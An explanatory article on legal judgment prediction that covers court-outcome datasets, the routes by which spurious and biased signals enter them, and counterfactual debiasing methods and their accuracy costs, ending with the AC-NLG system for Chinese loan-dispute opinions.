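# Bias and counterfactual debiasing in legal judgment prediction: how it works and what it costs in accuracy

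## Predicting court outcomes from case text, and how unwanted signals get in

Legal judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from a written account of the case. Lawyers and political scientists have worked on it since at least the 1960s, at first by applying statistics to small samples of cases. The field grew quickly once courts began to publish their judgments online in bulk. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from the preceding ten years. 78 used Chinese cases, and at least 27 used cases of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights.

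### The task and the models

A published judgment usually has sections on the parties, the facts, the court's reasons and the decision. Researchers typically give a model the facts section as input and use the decision from the same document as the correct answer, or label. The type of label depends on the court. For European Court of Human Rights cases, it is "violation" or "no violation", or a list of the Convention articles that the state violated. For criminal cases, it may be the verdict, the charge, the law article that applies or the length of the sentence.

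Some systems also write the court's view, the part of a judgment that states the decision on the claims and the reasons for it. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) lists one dataset for this purpose, with 171,981 Chinese criminal cases that each have one defendant and one charge.

The best-known dataset in the field is CAIL2018, named after the Chinese AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (*CAIL2018*, 2018) started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from the website where China's Supreme People's Court publishes decisions. They kept only judgments with a single defendant, and dropped charges and law articles that occurred fewer than 30 times. That left 2,676,075 cases, covering 183 law articles and 202 charges. Their sample entry, for a defendant named Hu, contains a short description of the facts, article 234 of the criminal law, the charge of intentional injury and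 a term of 12 months. Many later experiments use one of two subsets, CAIL-small and CAIL-big, which have 101,619 and 1,587,979 training cases respectively, according to *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024).

Older models, usually support vector machines (SVMs), count words and short phrases and learn a weight for each. From about 2019, researchers turned to BERT, a text encoder pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. BERT converts a passage into a list of numbers, and a small classifier converts those numbers into a probability for each outcome. Standard BERT takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, but a statement of facts often runs to 2,000 words. Researchers therefore use hierarchical BERT, which splits the text, encodes the pieces separately and combines the results. LegalBERT is a version of BERT pretrained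 on legal documents.

Large language models need no training on the task; a researcher can describe it in a prompt. *Vichara* (2026), a system for Indian appeals, prompts a model to output 1 if the court granted all or part of what the appellant wanted and 0 otherwise. It uses another prompt to generate a structured legal explanation.

Courts already use tools of this kind, most openly in China. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), an Oxford survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes several systems that use past cases to suggest sentences to judges or prosecutors, including Shanghai's 206 System and Xiao Baogong. A platform in Jiangsu province compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if they differ by more than a fixed threshold. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) cites a 2023 official report that 91% of Chinese courts had "smart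 sentencing" tools. Official policy leaves the decision to the judge, and the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Much of the use is more clerical. The Shenzhen system described in Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (2026) covers 85 procedures, from case filing to document preparation. Judges in England and Wales now have a Microsoft AI assistant, and the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) warns that deployment there is outpacing independent evidence about its effects. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, found that individual judges around the world use AI tools, often ad hoc.

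### Finished judgments and open cases

The facts section of a judgment is a court's account of what happened, not a neutral record. The two sides usually tell different stories, witnesses change theirs at the hearing, and a lower court has to choose between the versions. It then writes down the facts that matter under the legal rules it considers relevant. At the European Court of Human Rights, court staff draft the section while the case is going on. They finalise it only after the court has reached its decision, as Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. People who knew the outcome therefore helped word the section, although it does not state the outcome explicitly.

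*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva et al., 2023) therefore proposes splitting "prediction" into three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment. Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting finished judgments by outcome after removing the passages that reveal it. Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision from documents that existed before the court made it. Only forecasting is prediction in the sense a client means when she asks a lawyer about her chances. Most published systems do categorisation, which is usually called classification.

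In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues compared predictions of Strasbourg cases from finished judgments with predictions from earlier documents. For some applications, the court publishes a summary of the applicant's complaint, with questions to the government, often years before it rules. The researchers trained models on these summaries, then trained the same models on the facts sections of the eventual judgments in the same cases. On 540 cases from 2019, hierarchical BERT had a macro-F1 score (explained below; 1 is perfect) of 0.92 with the finished judgments and 0.64 with the early summaries. An SVM scored 0.79 and 0.65. Results for 2016 to 2018 show the same pattern. In 2020, the classification scores fell sharply and the advantage of the finished judgments almost disappeared. The researchers could not find the reason and treat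 that year as an anomaly.

They also checked whether the finished judgments gave better predictions only because they were longer. When they trimmed the facts to the length of the summaries, the SVM's score for 2019 rose slightly, to 0.83. They think the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. This is plausible, but the early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the final facts also reflect the government's reply and the court's own investigation. The gap therefore comes partly from hindsight and partly from better information, and the experiment cannot show how much comes from each.

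Of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, only 12, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting, and only 7 of those worked from text. Three more might qualify, but their data are private. The 12 papers reported performance between 56% and 79%, while some systems that classify finished judgments are claimed to reach 98% and 99%. These figures come from different courts and are only roughly comparable, but the lower performance in forecasting agrees with the Strasbourg experiment.

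Medvedeva and McBride conclude that CAIL2018 and similar benchmarks are of little or no help in predicting future judgments. They suggest instead collecting documents from pending cases, recording the predictions, and waiting for the courts to rule. Their criticism applies less to research on bias. Researchers can use finished judgments to test whether a model relies on the defendant's gender, though not to measure how much accuracy a lawyer would lose by using the debiased model on an open case.

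### Four routes for unwanted signals

Training rewards a model for using any feature of the text that predicts the recorded outcome, including features with no legal bearing on it, which are called spurious signals. These signals can enter at several points between the original dispute and the finished dataset.

Court staff write from templates, and the template may depend on what happened to the case. In one dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases, Santosh and colleagues found that paragraph numbers and the frequency of the word "represented" differed between the two outcomes, though neither has anything to do with human rights. Such drafting artefacts are often easy to remove if someone who knows the court notices them.

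Datasets of judgments also leave out disputes that never reach one. In 2020 the Strasbourg court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible, mostly without examining their merits, and decided 1,901 others in 762 cases. Violations are therefore much more common in a model trained on full judgments than among all the complaints people send in. Some parties who could appeal don't, and people avoid paying for hopeless lawsuits. In one set of Chinese private-loan disputes, the courts supported 76% of the claims, so a model can do fairly well on such data by always predicting that the lender will win.

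When the facts section of a criminal case follows the prosecution's account, a sentence such as "Hu struck the victim with a bottle" may present an allegation that Hu denies as if it were an established fact. A model trained mainly on such texts, most of them followed by convictions, can develop a guilty bias, meaning it predicts guilt even when the facts given do not establish the charge.

A one-sided account may also tilt predictions outside criminal law, but the evidence from Strasbourg is mixed. The early summaries there give the applicant's version, and Medvedeva and colleagues thought this tilted their models, which all scored better on violations than on non-violations. However, violations were also more common in the test data, which alone raises the type of score they used. Measured by the share of each group recognised in 2019, the SVM did lean towards violations, finding 77% of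 them and 53% of non-violations, but hierarchical BERT did not, finding 63% and 67%.

Finally, the text may reveal who the parties are, and past courts may have treated some groups worse. Suppose judges in one district gave migrants longer prison sentences than locals for the same theft. A model trained on their judgments will learn the difference, and it will score better for doing so if the test cases come from the same district. Unfairness in the recorded decisions that serve as the correct answers is called label bias. Deleting the "place of origin" field may not help much, since names, addresses and occupations can carry the same information.

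Researchers disagree about which identities a model should ignore. Santosh and colleagues treat the identity of the accused state as a distraction, reasoning that a judge will not find a violation merely because of which government is accused. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately left locations in, reasoning that some countries are notorious for violating specific rights and that judges know this too. They wanted to forecast what the court would do, and said that removing such information makes more sense in a system that makes decisions. Information about the judges can also be predictive. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling reached an average accuracy of 65% on Strasbourg cases using only the judges' surnames.

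### Confounders, counterfactuals and debiasing

Several of these problems involve a confounder, a factor that influences both the input text and the outcome and so creates a misleading link between them. For example, when an applicant misses the deadline, the court needs fewer facts to declare the complaint inadmissible, so the text tends to be short. The dataset that Santosh and colleagues examined also records the case as "no violation", although the court never looked at whether there was one. A model trained on these cases will associate short texts with lawful conduct by the state, even though the missed deadline explains both the short text and the recorded outcome.

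One way to test whether a model relies on a signal is to change that signal and compare the predictions. A counterfactual example is a copy of a case with only one feature changed. For instance, one could change "Mr" to "Ms" in the CAIL2018 entry for Hu and have the model predict the prison sentence again. The original and the copy form a matched pair, and their predictions should agree if the law makes no distinction between men and women for this offence. The editing is difficult because gender may also show in a first name or a later mention of a pregnancy, and a careless copy can describe a person who could not exist.

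Debiasing is any change to data, training, model weights or prompting meant to stop a model from relying on a spurious or forbidden signal. A simple example is deleting paragraph numbers. Other methods add counterfactual copies of cases to the training set, or penalise the model during training if its internal representation of a case still reveals the unwanted feature.

### Measuring the errors

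Whether debiasing makes a model less accurate depends partly on how accuracy is measured. In a hypothetical set of 100 criminal cases, 90 should end in conviction and 10 in acquittal. Model A predicts conviction in every case. Model B predicts some convictions and some acquittals, and gets some of each wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cases that should end in conviction | 90 guilty, 0 not guilty | 80 guilty, 10 not guilty |
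| 10 cases that should end in acquittal | 10 guilty, 0 not guilty | 2 guilty, 8 not guilty |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| False guilty rate (FGR) | 100% | 20% |
| False not-guilty rate (FNR) | 0% | 11% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that a model predicts correctly. Model A has the highest accuracy, even though it predicts the same verdict regardless of the case text.

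Precision and recall are calculated separately for each verdict. Model B predicts "not guilty" 18 times and is right 8 times, so its precision for that verdict is 8/18, or 44%. It correctly predicts 8 of the 10 acquittals, so its recall is 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. Model B's F1 is 0.57 for "not guilty" and 0.93 for "guilty". Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores, 0.75, so the 10 acquittals count as much as the 90 convictions. Model A never predicts "not guilty" and by convention gets an F1 of zero for it, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47 despite an F1 of 0.95 for "guilty".

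The false guilty rate is the share of cases deserving acquittal that the model labels guilty, which is 2 out of 10 for Model B. The false not-guilty rate is the share of cases deserving conviction that the model labels not guilty, which is 10 out of 90 for Model B. (Elsewhere in machine learning, FNR stands for "false negative rate", which is the same quantity if "guilty" is the positive answer.) Model B makes eight fewer false guilty predictions than Model A but ten more false not-guilty predictions, so its accuracy is two percentage points lower. How to weigh wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals is a legal and moral question that no metric can settle.

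Real data can be just as lopsided. In CAIL2018, the ten most common charges cover 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest only 0.12%. Xiao and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model that predates BERT, to predict the charges. Its accuracy was 97.6%, but its recall averaged over all charges was only 21.4%, so it missed most cases of the typical rare charge. Their SVM had lower accuracy, at 94.0%, but higher average recall, at 56.2%. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) reports a similar imbalance in human rights cases, where a BERT classifier reached an F1 of 75.06 out of 100 on positive outcomes and 10.09 on negative ones.

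The accuracy cost of debiasing is any drop in predictive performance that follows it. The figure means little without the metric and the test set. For example, on the same 100 cases, replacing Model A with Model B lowers accuracy by two points but raises macro-F1 by 28 points.

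## When removing a signal should lower accuracy and when it should not

How much debiasing lowers accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In a made-up set of 1,000 criminal cases, half the defendants belong to group X and half to group Y. In each group, the evidence is strong in 250 cases and weak in 250. Courts convict every defendant when the evidence is strong. When it is weak, they convict nobody from group X but 60% of the defendants from group Y.

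| | Recorded convictions | Model that uses group | Model that ignores group |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, strong evidence (250) | 250 | guilty | guilty |
| X, weak evidence (250) | 0 | not guilty | not guilty |
| Y, strong evidence (250) | 250 | guilty | guilty |
| Y, weak evidence (250) | 150 | guilty | not guilty |
| Agreement with recorded outcomes | | 90% | 85% |
| Agreement with the evidence | | 75% | 100% |

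A model trained on these records is most accurate when it predicts the more common outcome in each row. For weak evidence against Y, that outcome is "guilty", which was recorded in 150 of 250 cases. Across all rows, the model matches 900 of the 1,000 recorded outcomes. A model without access to the group has to make the same prediction for all 500 weak-evidence cases. Only 150 of those ended in conviction, so its most accurate prediction is "not guilty", and it matches 850 outcomes in total.

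If the law requires acquittal on weak evidence, the ranking of the two models reverses. The model that uses group is wrong about all 250 weak cases against Y, while the model that ignores group is right every time. The 150 recorded outcomes it fails to match are convictions the courts should not have made. Macro-F1 has the same problem as accuracy because it is also calculated from the recorded outcomes, and it falls from 0.88 to 0.85 when the model ignores group.

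### Four situations

Whether the five-point drop matters depends on why weak cases in Y end in conviction more often.

| Situation | Familiar test, before and after removing the signal | Test that matters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 90%, 85% | 75%, 100% |
| Artefact that disappears in use | 90%, 85% | 75%, 85% |
| Signal that adds nothing | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |
| Proxy for a legally relevant fact | 90%, 85% | 90%, 85% |

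Label bias is the case just described: there is a measured cost but a real gain.

For the artefact, suppose that X and Y are two drafting templates, and that clerks tend to pick template Y after a conviction. The recorded outcomes are now correct, and the 150 convictions in weak cases have reasons that the text leaves out. A model that uses the template scores 90% on judgments from the same court. Then the court starts assigning templates at random, and 30% of the weak cases in each template end in conviction. The model still predicts "guilty" for weak cases in template Y, so it is right in 75 of those 250 cases and in 175 of the 250 weak cases in template X. Its overall accuracy drops to 75%, while a model that does not use the template stays at 85%.

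If courts convict in 30% of the weak cases in both groups, the group carries no information beyond the evidence, and removing it does not lower accuracy. But unchanged accuracy does not prove that the courts treat the groups alike. If they convicted in 40% of the weak cases against Y and in none of those against X, "not guilty" would still be the better guess in every weak case. The models with and without the group would predict the same verdicts and both be 90% accurate, despite the discrimination in the records.

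Finally, suppose that Y is a police district that files confessions separately, so the facts section does not mention them, and that 150 of the defendants in its weak cases had confessed. Their convictions are then correct. The district serves as a proxy for the confession, and removing it lowers real accuracy by five points. But the model that uses the district would also predict convictions for 100 people who never confessed, only because of where their cases arose. Adding the confessions to the input would be better than either keeping or removing the district, since it would make all 1,000 predictions correct without using the district.

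The recorded outcomes for label bias and for the proxy are identical in every row of the first table, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two situations. Distinguishing them requires an assumption about what caused the outcomes, which is why researchers turned to causal definitions of fairness.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. They write A for the protected attribute, such as race, X for the other recorded facts, and U for background factors that none of the recorded variables cause. The prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

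P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means setting A to a value by intervention. Both sides concern the same person, with recorded facts x and actual group a.

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps. The researcher first infers the person's background factors from the recorded facts, then changes the person's group, and finally works out which other facts would have changed as a result and predicts again. If employers discriminate against migrants, for example, an unemployed migrant might have a job in the counterfactual version. Changing only the stated place of origin in a case file leaves the person unemployed, so it tests a narrower kind of influence.

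Some methods deliberately use the narrower test. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, call a model fair if flipping the protected attribute, with all other inputs fixed, doesn't change its prediction. They run the model on each case with both values of the attribute and average the two predictions. On three tabular datasets about income, criminal defendants and credit, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. The method needs no causal model, but any effect of group membership on the other inputs remains.

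The full definition needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or through other variables. Often few or no such variables exist. Otherwise, one can estimate a hidden factor, such as a student's knowledge, that influences the recorded facts but does not depend on race. This requires assuming equations that relate the hidden factor, race and the recorded facts. Many sets of equations fit the same data equally well but imply different counterfactuals, and even experiments on every variable could not show which set is right.

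The graph can also show that deleting the protected attribute makes a model less fair. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that uses only the colour of the car will overcharge them. A linear model that uses both colour and race can correct for the group's taste in cars and recover the part of the colour preference that comes from aggression.

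In the example of the 1,000 cases, ignoring the group is counterfactually fair only if group membership has no effect on the evidence. If police search members of Y more often, they will find more evidence against members of Y, and a model that relies on the strength of the evidence will reproduce that difference in its predictions. Whether it should is a legal question. A variant called path-specific fairness lets the researcher allow some causal routes and block others, for example by letting a criminal record count even though policing affects who has one.

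### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of cause

Templates and paragraph numbers are not protected attributes, but the same reasoning applies to them. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have read if Z had been z. When Z is a protected attribute, this amounts to counterfactual fairness.

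Researchers rarely have both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern an invariant model must produce in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the outcome or the outcome causes the text. The text causes the outcome when, for example, readers decide whether a product review is helpful. In that case, if Z and the outcome are linked only by a common cause, an invariant model must give the same distribution of predictions for every value of Z. Fairness researchers call this condition demographic parity. The outcome causes the text when, for example, a reviewer settles on a star rating and writes a review to explain it. The distribution must then be the same for every value of Z among reviews with the same rating, which fairness researchers call equalized odds.

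The same-outcome condition can also apply when the text causes the outcome, if the link with Z comes only from how cases entered the dataset. This matters for court data because many disputes never reach a judgment.

Legal data do not fit neatly into either category. When a judge reads a complaint and then rules on it, the text causes the outcome. But when court staff finalise the facts section after the ruling, the outcome partly shapes the text. Forecasting from early documents is therefore closer to the example of the helpful reviews, while classifying finished judgments involves both directions of causation.

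Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. In the 1,000 cases, the model that ignores group predicts "guilty" for half of X and half of Y, so it satisfies demographic parity. But among recorded convictions, it predicts "guilty" for all 250 defendants from X and only 250 of the 400 from Y. A penalty for unequal rates within each recorded outcome would push the model's predictions away from the evidence and towards the courts' bias.

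Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, where the outcome affects the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, for example to "thexxxxx", so that the spelling helped predict the rating. With the matching penalty, swapping the spellings changed only 1.4% of the predicted ratings. With the wrong penalty, it changed 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy.

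Another experiment used natural reviews. The researchers selected the training data so that positive sentiment and the label agreed only 30% of the time, then varied this share in the test data. An ordinary model learned to rely on the link, and on the helpfulness task it did worse than chance when the share reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty did somewhat worse on data like the training set and better on the shifted data, as expected for an artefact that disappears in use. In the data where the outcome shapes the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

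Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model that must be invariant to sentiment cannot use the part of the detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail would improve predictions everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model is not in general the best choice for unfamiliar data, but that it is, under some further conditions, when the link between the signal and the outcome is purely spurious, as it is for an artefact but not for a proxy.

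The legal experiments enforce similar requirements through other methods, such as adversarial training and backdoor adjustment. Adversarial training penalises a model if a second model can recover the unwanted signal. Backdoor adjustment averages over the values of a confounder.

### Arguments over the trade-off

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal fairness rules usually lead to decisions that are worse for everyone involved than an available alternative. Their main example is a college with a limited number of places, where all the decision makers want more graduates and differ only in how much they also value diversity. The researchers prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, if a policy satisfies counterfactual fairness, there is another policy with the same number of places that all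 the decision makers would prefer. The same holds for several related rules. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each rule they tried led to fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had.

Counterfactual fairness turned admission into a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. Fairness requires the applicant with the highest chance of admission to have the same chance as the average of the people that applicant might have been in the other racial group. None of those people can have a higher chance, so the average can only be that high if they all have the same chance as the applicant. If the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have this chance, and the same argument in reverse applies to everyone in the applicant's own group. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and age had no causal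 link to race, it could base admission on age alone, but still not on test score.

The lottery result has exceptions. If a change of race would move every test score by the same fixed amount, the college could use a different cut-off for each group instead of a lottery. One of the models that Kusner and colleagues propose relies on this assumption to avoid the lottery.

*Unlocking Fairness* by Wick and colleagues (2019) disputes that fairness and accuracy conflict at all. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a dataset and scored models on both the fair and the biased versions. On the fair version, F1 and fairness rose together. Under selection bias, however, all the fairness methods failed except one that also learned from unlabelled data. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) also reports that fairness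 and accuracy can improve together. Its method, which picks training examples less affected by label bias, reached higher test accuracy than the alternatives.

These arguments are compatible because they make different assumptions about the outcomes. Nilforoshan and colleagues treat graduation as a goal that everyone accepts, and race as information about how to reach it. This resembles the proxy situation. Wick and colleagues assume that the recorded labels are wrong and that fair labels exist to score predictions against.

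The college argument applies poorly to criminal verdicts. A court has no fixed number of convictions to hand out, and few people would accept convicting members of one group on weaker evidence to improve the overall result. The argument is more relevant to bail, where the court predicts a later event. The lottery is still a warning for all legal prediction, because a strict causal rule may leave a model with little to use if most facts in the file depend partly on group membership. The argument from label bias is hard to apply in practice because nobody has an unbiased copy of a country's criminal verdicts. Wick and colleagues had fair labels because they had added the bias themselves.

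### Costs on the law-school data

Researchers have repeatedly used a survey of students at 163 US law schools to measure how much counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy. The data are tables rather than case texts, and list each student's race, sex, undergraduate grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The task is to predict each student's average grade in the first year. The usual measure is root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight; lower is better.

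Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades with an RMSE of 0.873 using all the information and 0.894 without race and sex. Their fair model that predicts from an estimate of hidden knowledge had an RMSE of 0.929, and their fair model that assumes race and sex shift everyone's scores by fixed amounts had an RMSE of 0.918. These errors are 5–6% higher than the full model's. But Kusner and colleagues also believe that race and sex bias the grades, so part of this increase may reflect label bias rather than a real loss of accuracy.

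Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, correct the predictions of an existing model instead of training a new one. They sort students by estimated ability and rank each student's predicted grade among students of the same race and similar ability. The corrected prediction is the average of the grades predicted at that rank across racial groups. When they compared Black and white students, this correction removed about 99% of the measured counterfactual unfairness and raised RMSE by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% for the hidden-knowledge method. A method that only equalises the overall distribution of predictions raised RMSE by 5.2% but left about 9% of the unfairness. They also prove that, with enough data, their correction does not reduce accuracy if the original model is already fair.

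The result depends heavily on the estimate of ability. When Generali Lince and colleagues estimated it with a standard neural network, RMSE rose by only 0.2%, but the estimate still contained information about race, and 77% of the original gap between the groups' predictions remained. After they trained the network to remove that information, the gap almost vanished and the increase in RMSE grew to 2.7%. A small loss of accuracy can therefore mean that the method has not removed the signal.

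*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna et al., 2026) reports a squared error of 0.758 for an ordinary model and 0.827 to 0.829 for three fair ones, an increase of about 9%, or 4% to 5% in RMSE. The paper's own method leaves the model's predictions unchanged and adds a range that should contain the true grade 90% of the time and does not depend on race. Meeting both conditions widened the average range from 2.85 to 3.11, which made the predictions less precise.

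These percentages make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is, because first-year grades are hard to predict. In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the full model had an RMSE of 0.883, and predicting the same grade for every student gave 0.940. The fair model's RMSE was 0.902, only 2% worse than the full model's, but it lost a third of the improvement over the constant guess. The loss was greater on census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The full model was right 79.1% of the time and a constant guess 72.4%, while the counterfactually fair models were right between 72.7% and 74.8% of the time.

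Guldogan and colleagues also tried to predict people's professions from short biographies without letting gender affect the result. They made the counterfactuals by reversing the gender component of BERT's numerical representation of each biography. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to between 79.5% and 79.9%, which suggests that gender added little information to the rest of the biography.

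## Generating court opinions in Chinese loan disputes

Chinese courts usually side with the lender in disputes over private loans. In *De-Biased Court's View Generation with Causality*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2020) built AC-NLG ("Attentional and Counterfactual based Natural Language Generation"), a system that drafts the court's view in these disputes. They wanted to keep it from favouring lenders merely because most lenders in the training data had won. They treated the imbalance in outcomes as a form of confounding and used backdoor adjustment, a method from causal inference, to correct for it.

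The data come from China's official website for court documents. Wu and colleagues split each judgment into the plaintiff's claims, the facts and the court's view, which average 78, 158 and 194 tokens. People with legal training labelled a case "supported" if the court accepted every claim and "unsupported" otherwise. Of the 66,904 cases, 51,087 (76%) were supported. The unsupported group includes lenders who recovered the loan but not the interest, as well as those who recovered nothing. Wu and colleagues describe the dataset as public, but their repository, *AC NLG*, contains only the code, and the data are available by email.

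Earlier work on criminal cases gave the model the charge and had it generate only the reasons. Wu and colleagues object that a judge has to work out the reasons before reaching a decision, so their system takes the claims and the facts and generates both the decision and the reasons. It needs the claims because a civil court rules only on what the plaintiff asks for.

They attribute the imbalance to plaintiffs suing when they expect to win. Because most of the resulting judgments support the plaintiff, a text generator trained on them tends to write a supportive opinion even when a claim should fail.

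### The backdoor adjustment

Wu and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph with four arrows:

u → D(J), D(J) → I, D(J) → V, I → V.

I is the input (claims and facts), V is the court's view, and D(J) is the dataset with its lopsided judgments. The unobserved factor u is plaintiffs' tendency to sue when they are likely to win. The model should learn only the effect of I on V, but D(J) influences both I and V, which creates a second link between them, I ← D(J) → V. Statisticians call this a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into I.

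Backdoor adjustment removes such a link by comparing similar cases. Suppose one court gets weaker cases than another and also writes longer statements of facts. In the combined data, lenders with long statements lose more often, even though length doesn't affect the ruling. The false link disappears when a researcher compares long and short statements within each court. The researcher then averages the two courts' results, weighting each by its share of all cases. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) uses the same weighted average to remove confounding from automatic image captions.

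In AC-NLG, the two groups are supported and unsupported cases. Let j be 1 if the court accepted every claim and 0 otherwise. By the law of total probability, an ordinary model learns

P(V | I) = Σⱼ P(V | I, j) P(j | I).

The first factor is the probability of an opinion given the case and the ruling, and the second is the probability of the ruling given the case. Wu and colleagues argue that if supported cases dominate the training data, P(j = 1 | I) is close to 1. The sum then reduces to roughly P(V | I, j = 1), and the model writes supportive opinions for every case.

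The adjusted version describes the opinion that would follow if someone set the input by intervention, written do(I):

P(V | do(I)) = Σⱼ P(V | do(I), j) P(j | do(I)).

Two assumptions simplify this. If j influences I and I does not influence j, then setting I leaves j as it was, so P(j | do(I)) = P(j). If j also accounts for the whole false link, then cases with the same j show the true effect of I, so P(V | do(I), j) = P(V | I, j). Substituting both gives

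P(V | do(I)) = Σⱼ P(V | I, j) P(j).

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in its weights. It replaces P(j | I), which depends on the case, with P(j), which is 0.76 for supported and 0.24 for unsupported in every case.

### Two drafts for every case

AC-NLG consists of an encoder, a predictor and two decoders.

The encoder converts each word into a vector, then passes the claims and the facts separately through a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that processes a text forwards and backwards and produces a new vector for each word that reflects its context. An attention layer compares every word in the facts with every word in the claims. It adds to each fact word a weighted sum of the claim vectors, with the most weight on the claim words that match it best. If the lender is claiming interest, for example, this can make a sentence about the interest rate more prominent. A second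 LSTM turns the result into h, a representation of the facts that takes the claims into account.

The predictor uses h to calculate the probability that the court accepted every claim. If the probability is above 0.5, it predicts "supported".

Each decoder uses h to write an opinion word by word. At every step it can pick a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 or copy one from the input, which helps with names and sums of money. The two decoders have the same structure but learn from different cases, because the training loss masks out one of them each time:

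- For a supported case, L_sup = L_gen and L_unsup = 0.
- For an unsupported case, L_sup = 0 and L_unsup = L_gen.
- The total is L_sup + L_unsup + 0.1 × L_pred.

L_gen measures how little probability the decoder assigned to the words of the real opinion, and L_pred measures the predictor's error. The decoder for unsupported cases never trains on a fully supportive opinion, however common these are, but the encoder learns from every case and from the errors of both decoders and the predictor.

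For a new case, each decoder generates a draft, and the predictor determines which one the user gets. Wu and colleagues call the decoders counterfactual because one of the two drafts always gives a ruling that the court did not make. The drafts give different rulings on the same case, whereas in a matched pair the case itself changes.

In one test case, the plaintiff wanted defendant B to repay $495,000 and defendant C to share the debt. The facts describe several loans to B and do not mention C. Wu and colleagues' main baseline was a pointer-generator network, a standard text generator that can also copy words from its input. It produced a draft that supported the plaintiff's whole claim without discussing C. AC-NLG's draft ordered B to repay the loan but rejected the claim against C for lack of evidence, as the real court had done. But the draft also treated C as an alleged guarantor, although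 neither the claims nor the facts mention a guarantee.

### Results

To test the predictor, Wu and colleagues compared the full model with three variants. One has no decoders and is trained only to classify cases. Another lacks the attention layer that links facts to claims. The third is the full model trained on oversampled data, in which unsupported cases are repeated until there are as many of them as supported cases.

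| Model | Recall, supported | Recall, unsupported | F1, supported | F1, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without decoders | 81.0 | 44.3 | 76.3 | 49.8 |
| AC-NLG with oversampling | 94.3 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 47.8 |
| AC-NLG without claim attention | 97.2 | 66.0 | 94.5 | 74.5 |
| AC-NLG | 95.9 | 72.9 | 94.6 | 76.9 |

AC-NLG's F1 was 27 points higher than the classifier's on unsupported cases and 18 points higher on supported ones. Accuracy did not fall, which is possible if the original model was missing useful evidence in the text.

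With oversampling, recall on unsupported cases fell from 72.9% to 38.6%. This is odd, because showing a classifier more examples of a rare outcome usually makes it predict that outcome more often. Wu and colleagues conclude that oversampling cannot fix the confounding, but they do not explain why recall fell so much.

The text itself improved less. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the draft and the real opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100. AC-NLG scored 50.8 and the pointer-generator network 48.8. A version with the claim-aware encoder but a single decoder scored 49.9, so the second decoder and the predictor account for a little under half of the two-point gain. Oversampling lowered ROUGE-L for all three systems Wu and colleagues tried it on, although it improved the pointer-generator network's scores on some other similarity measures.

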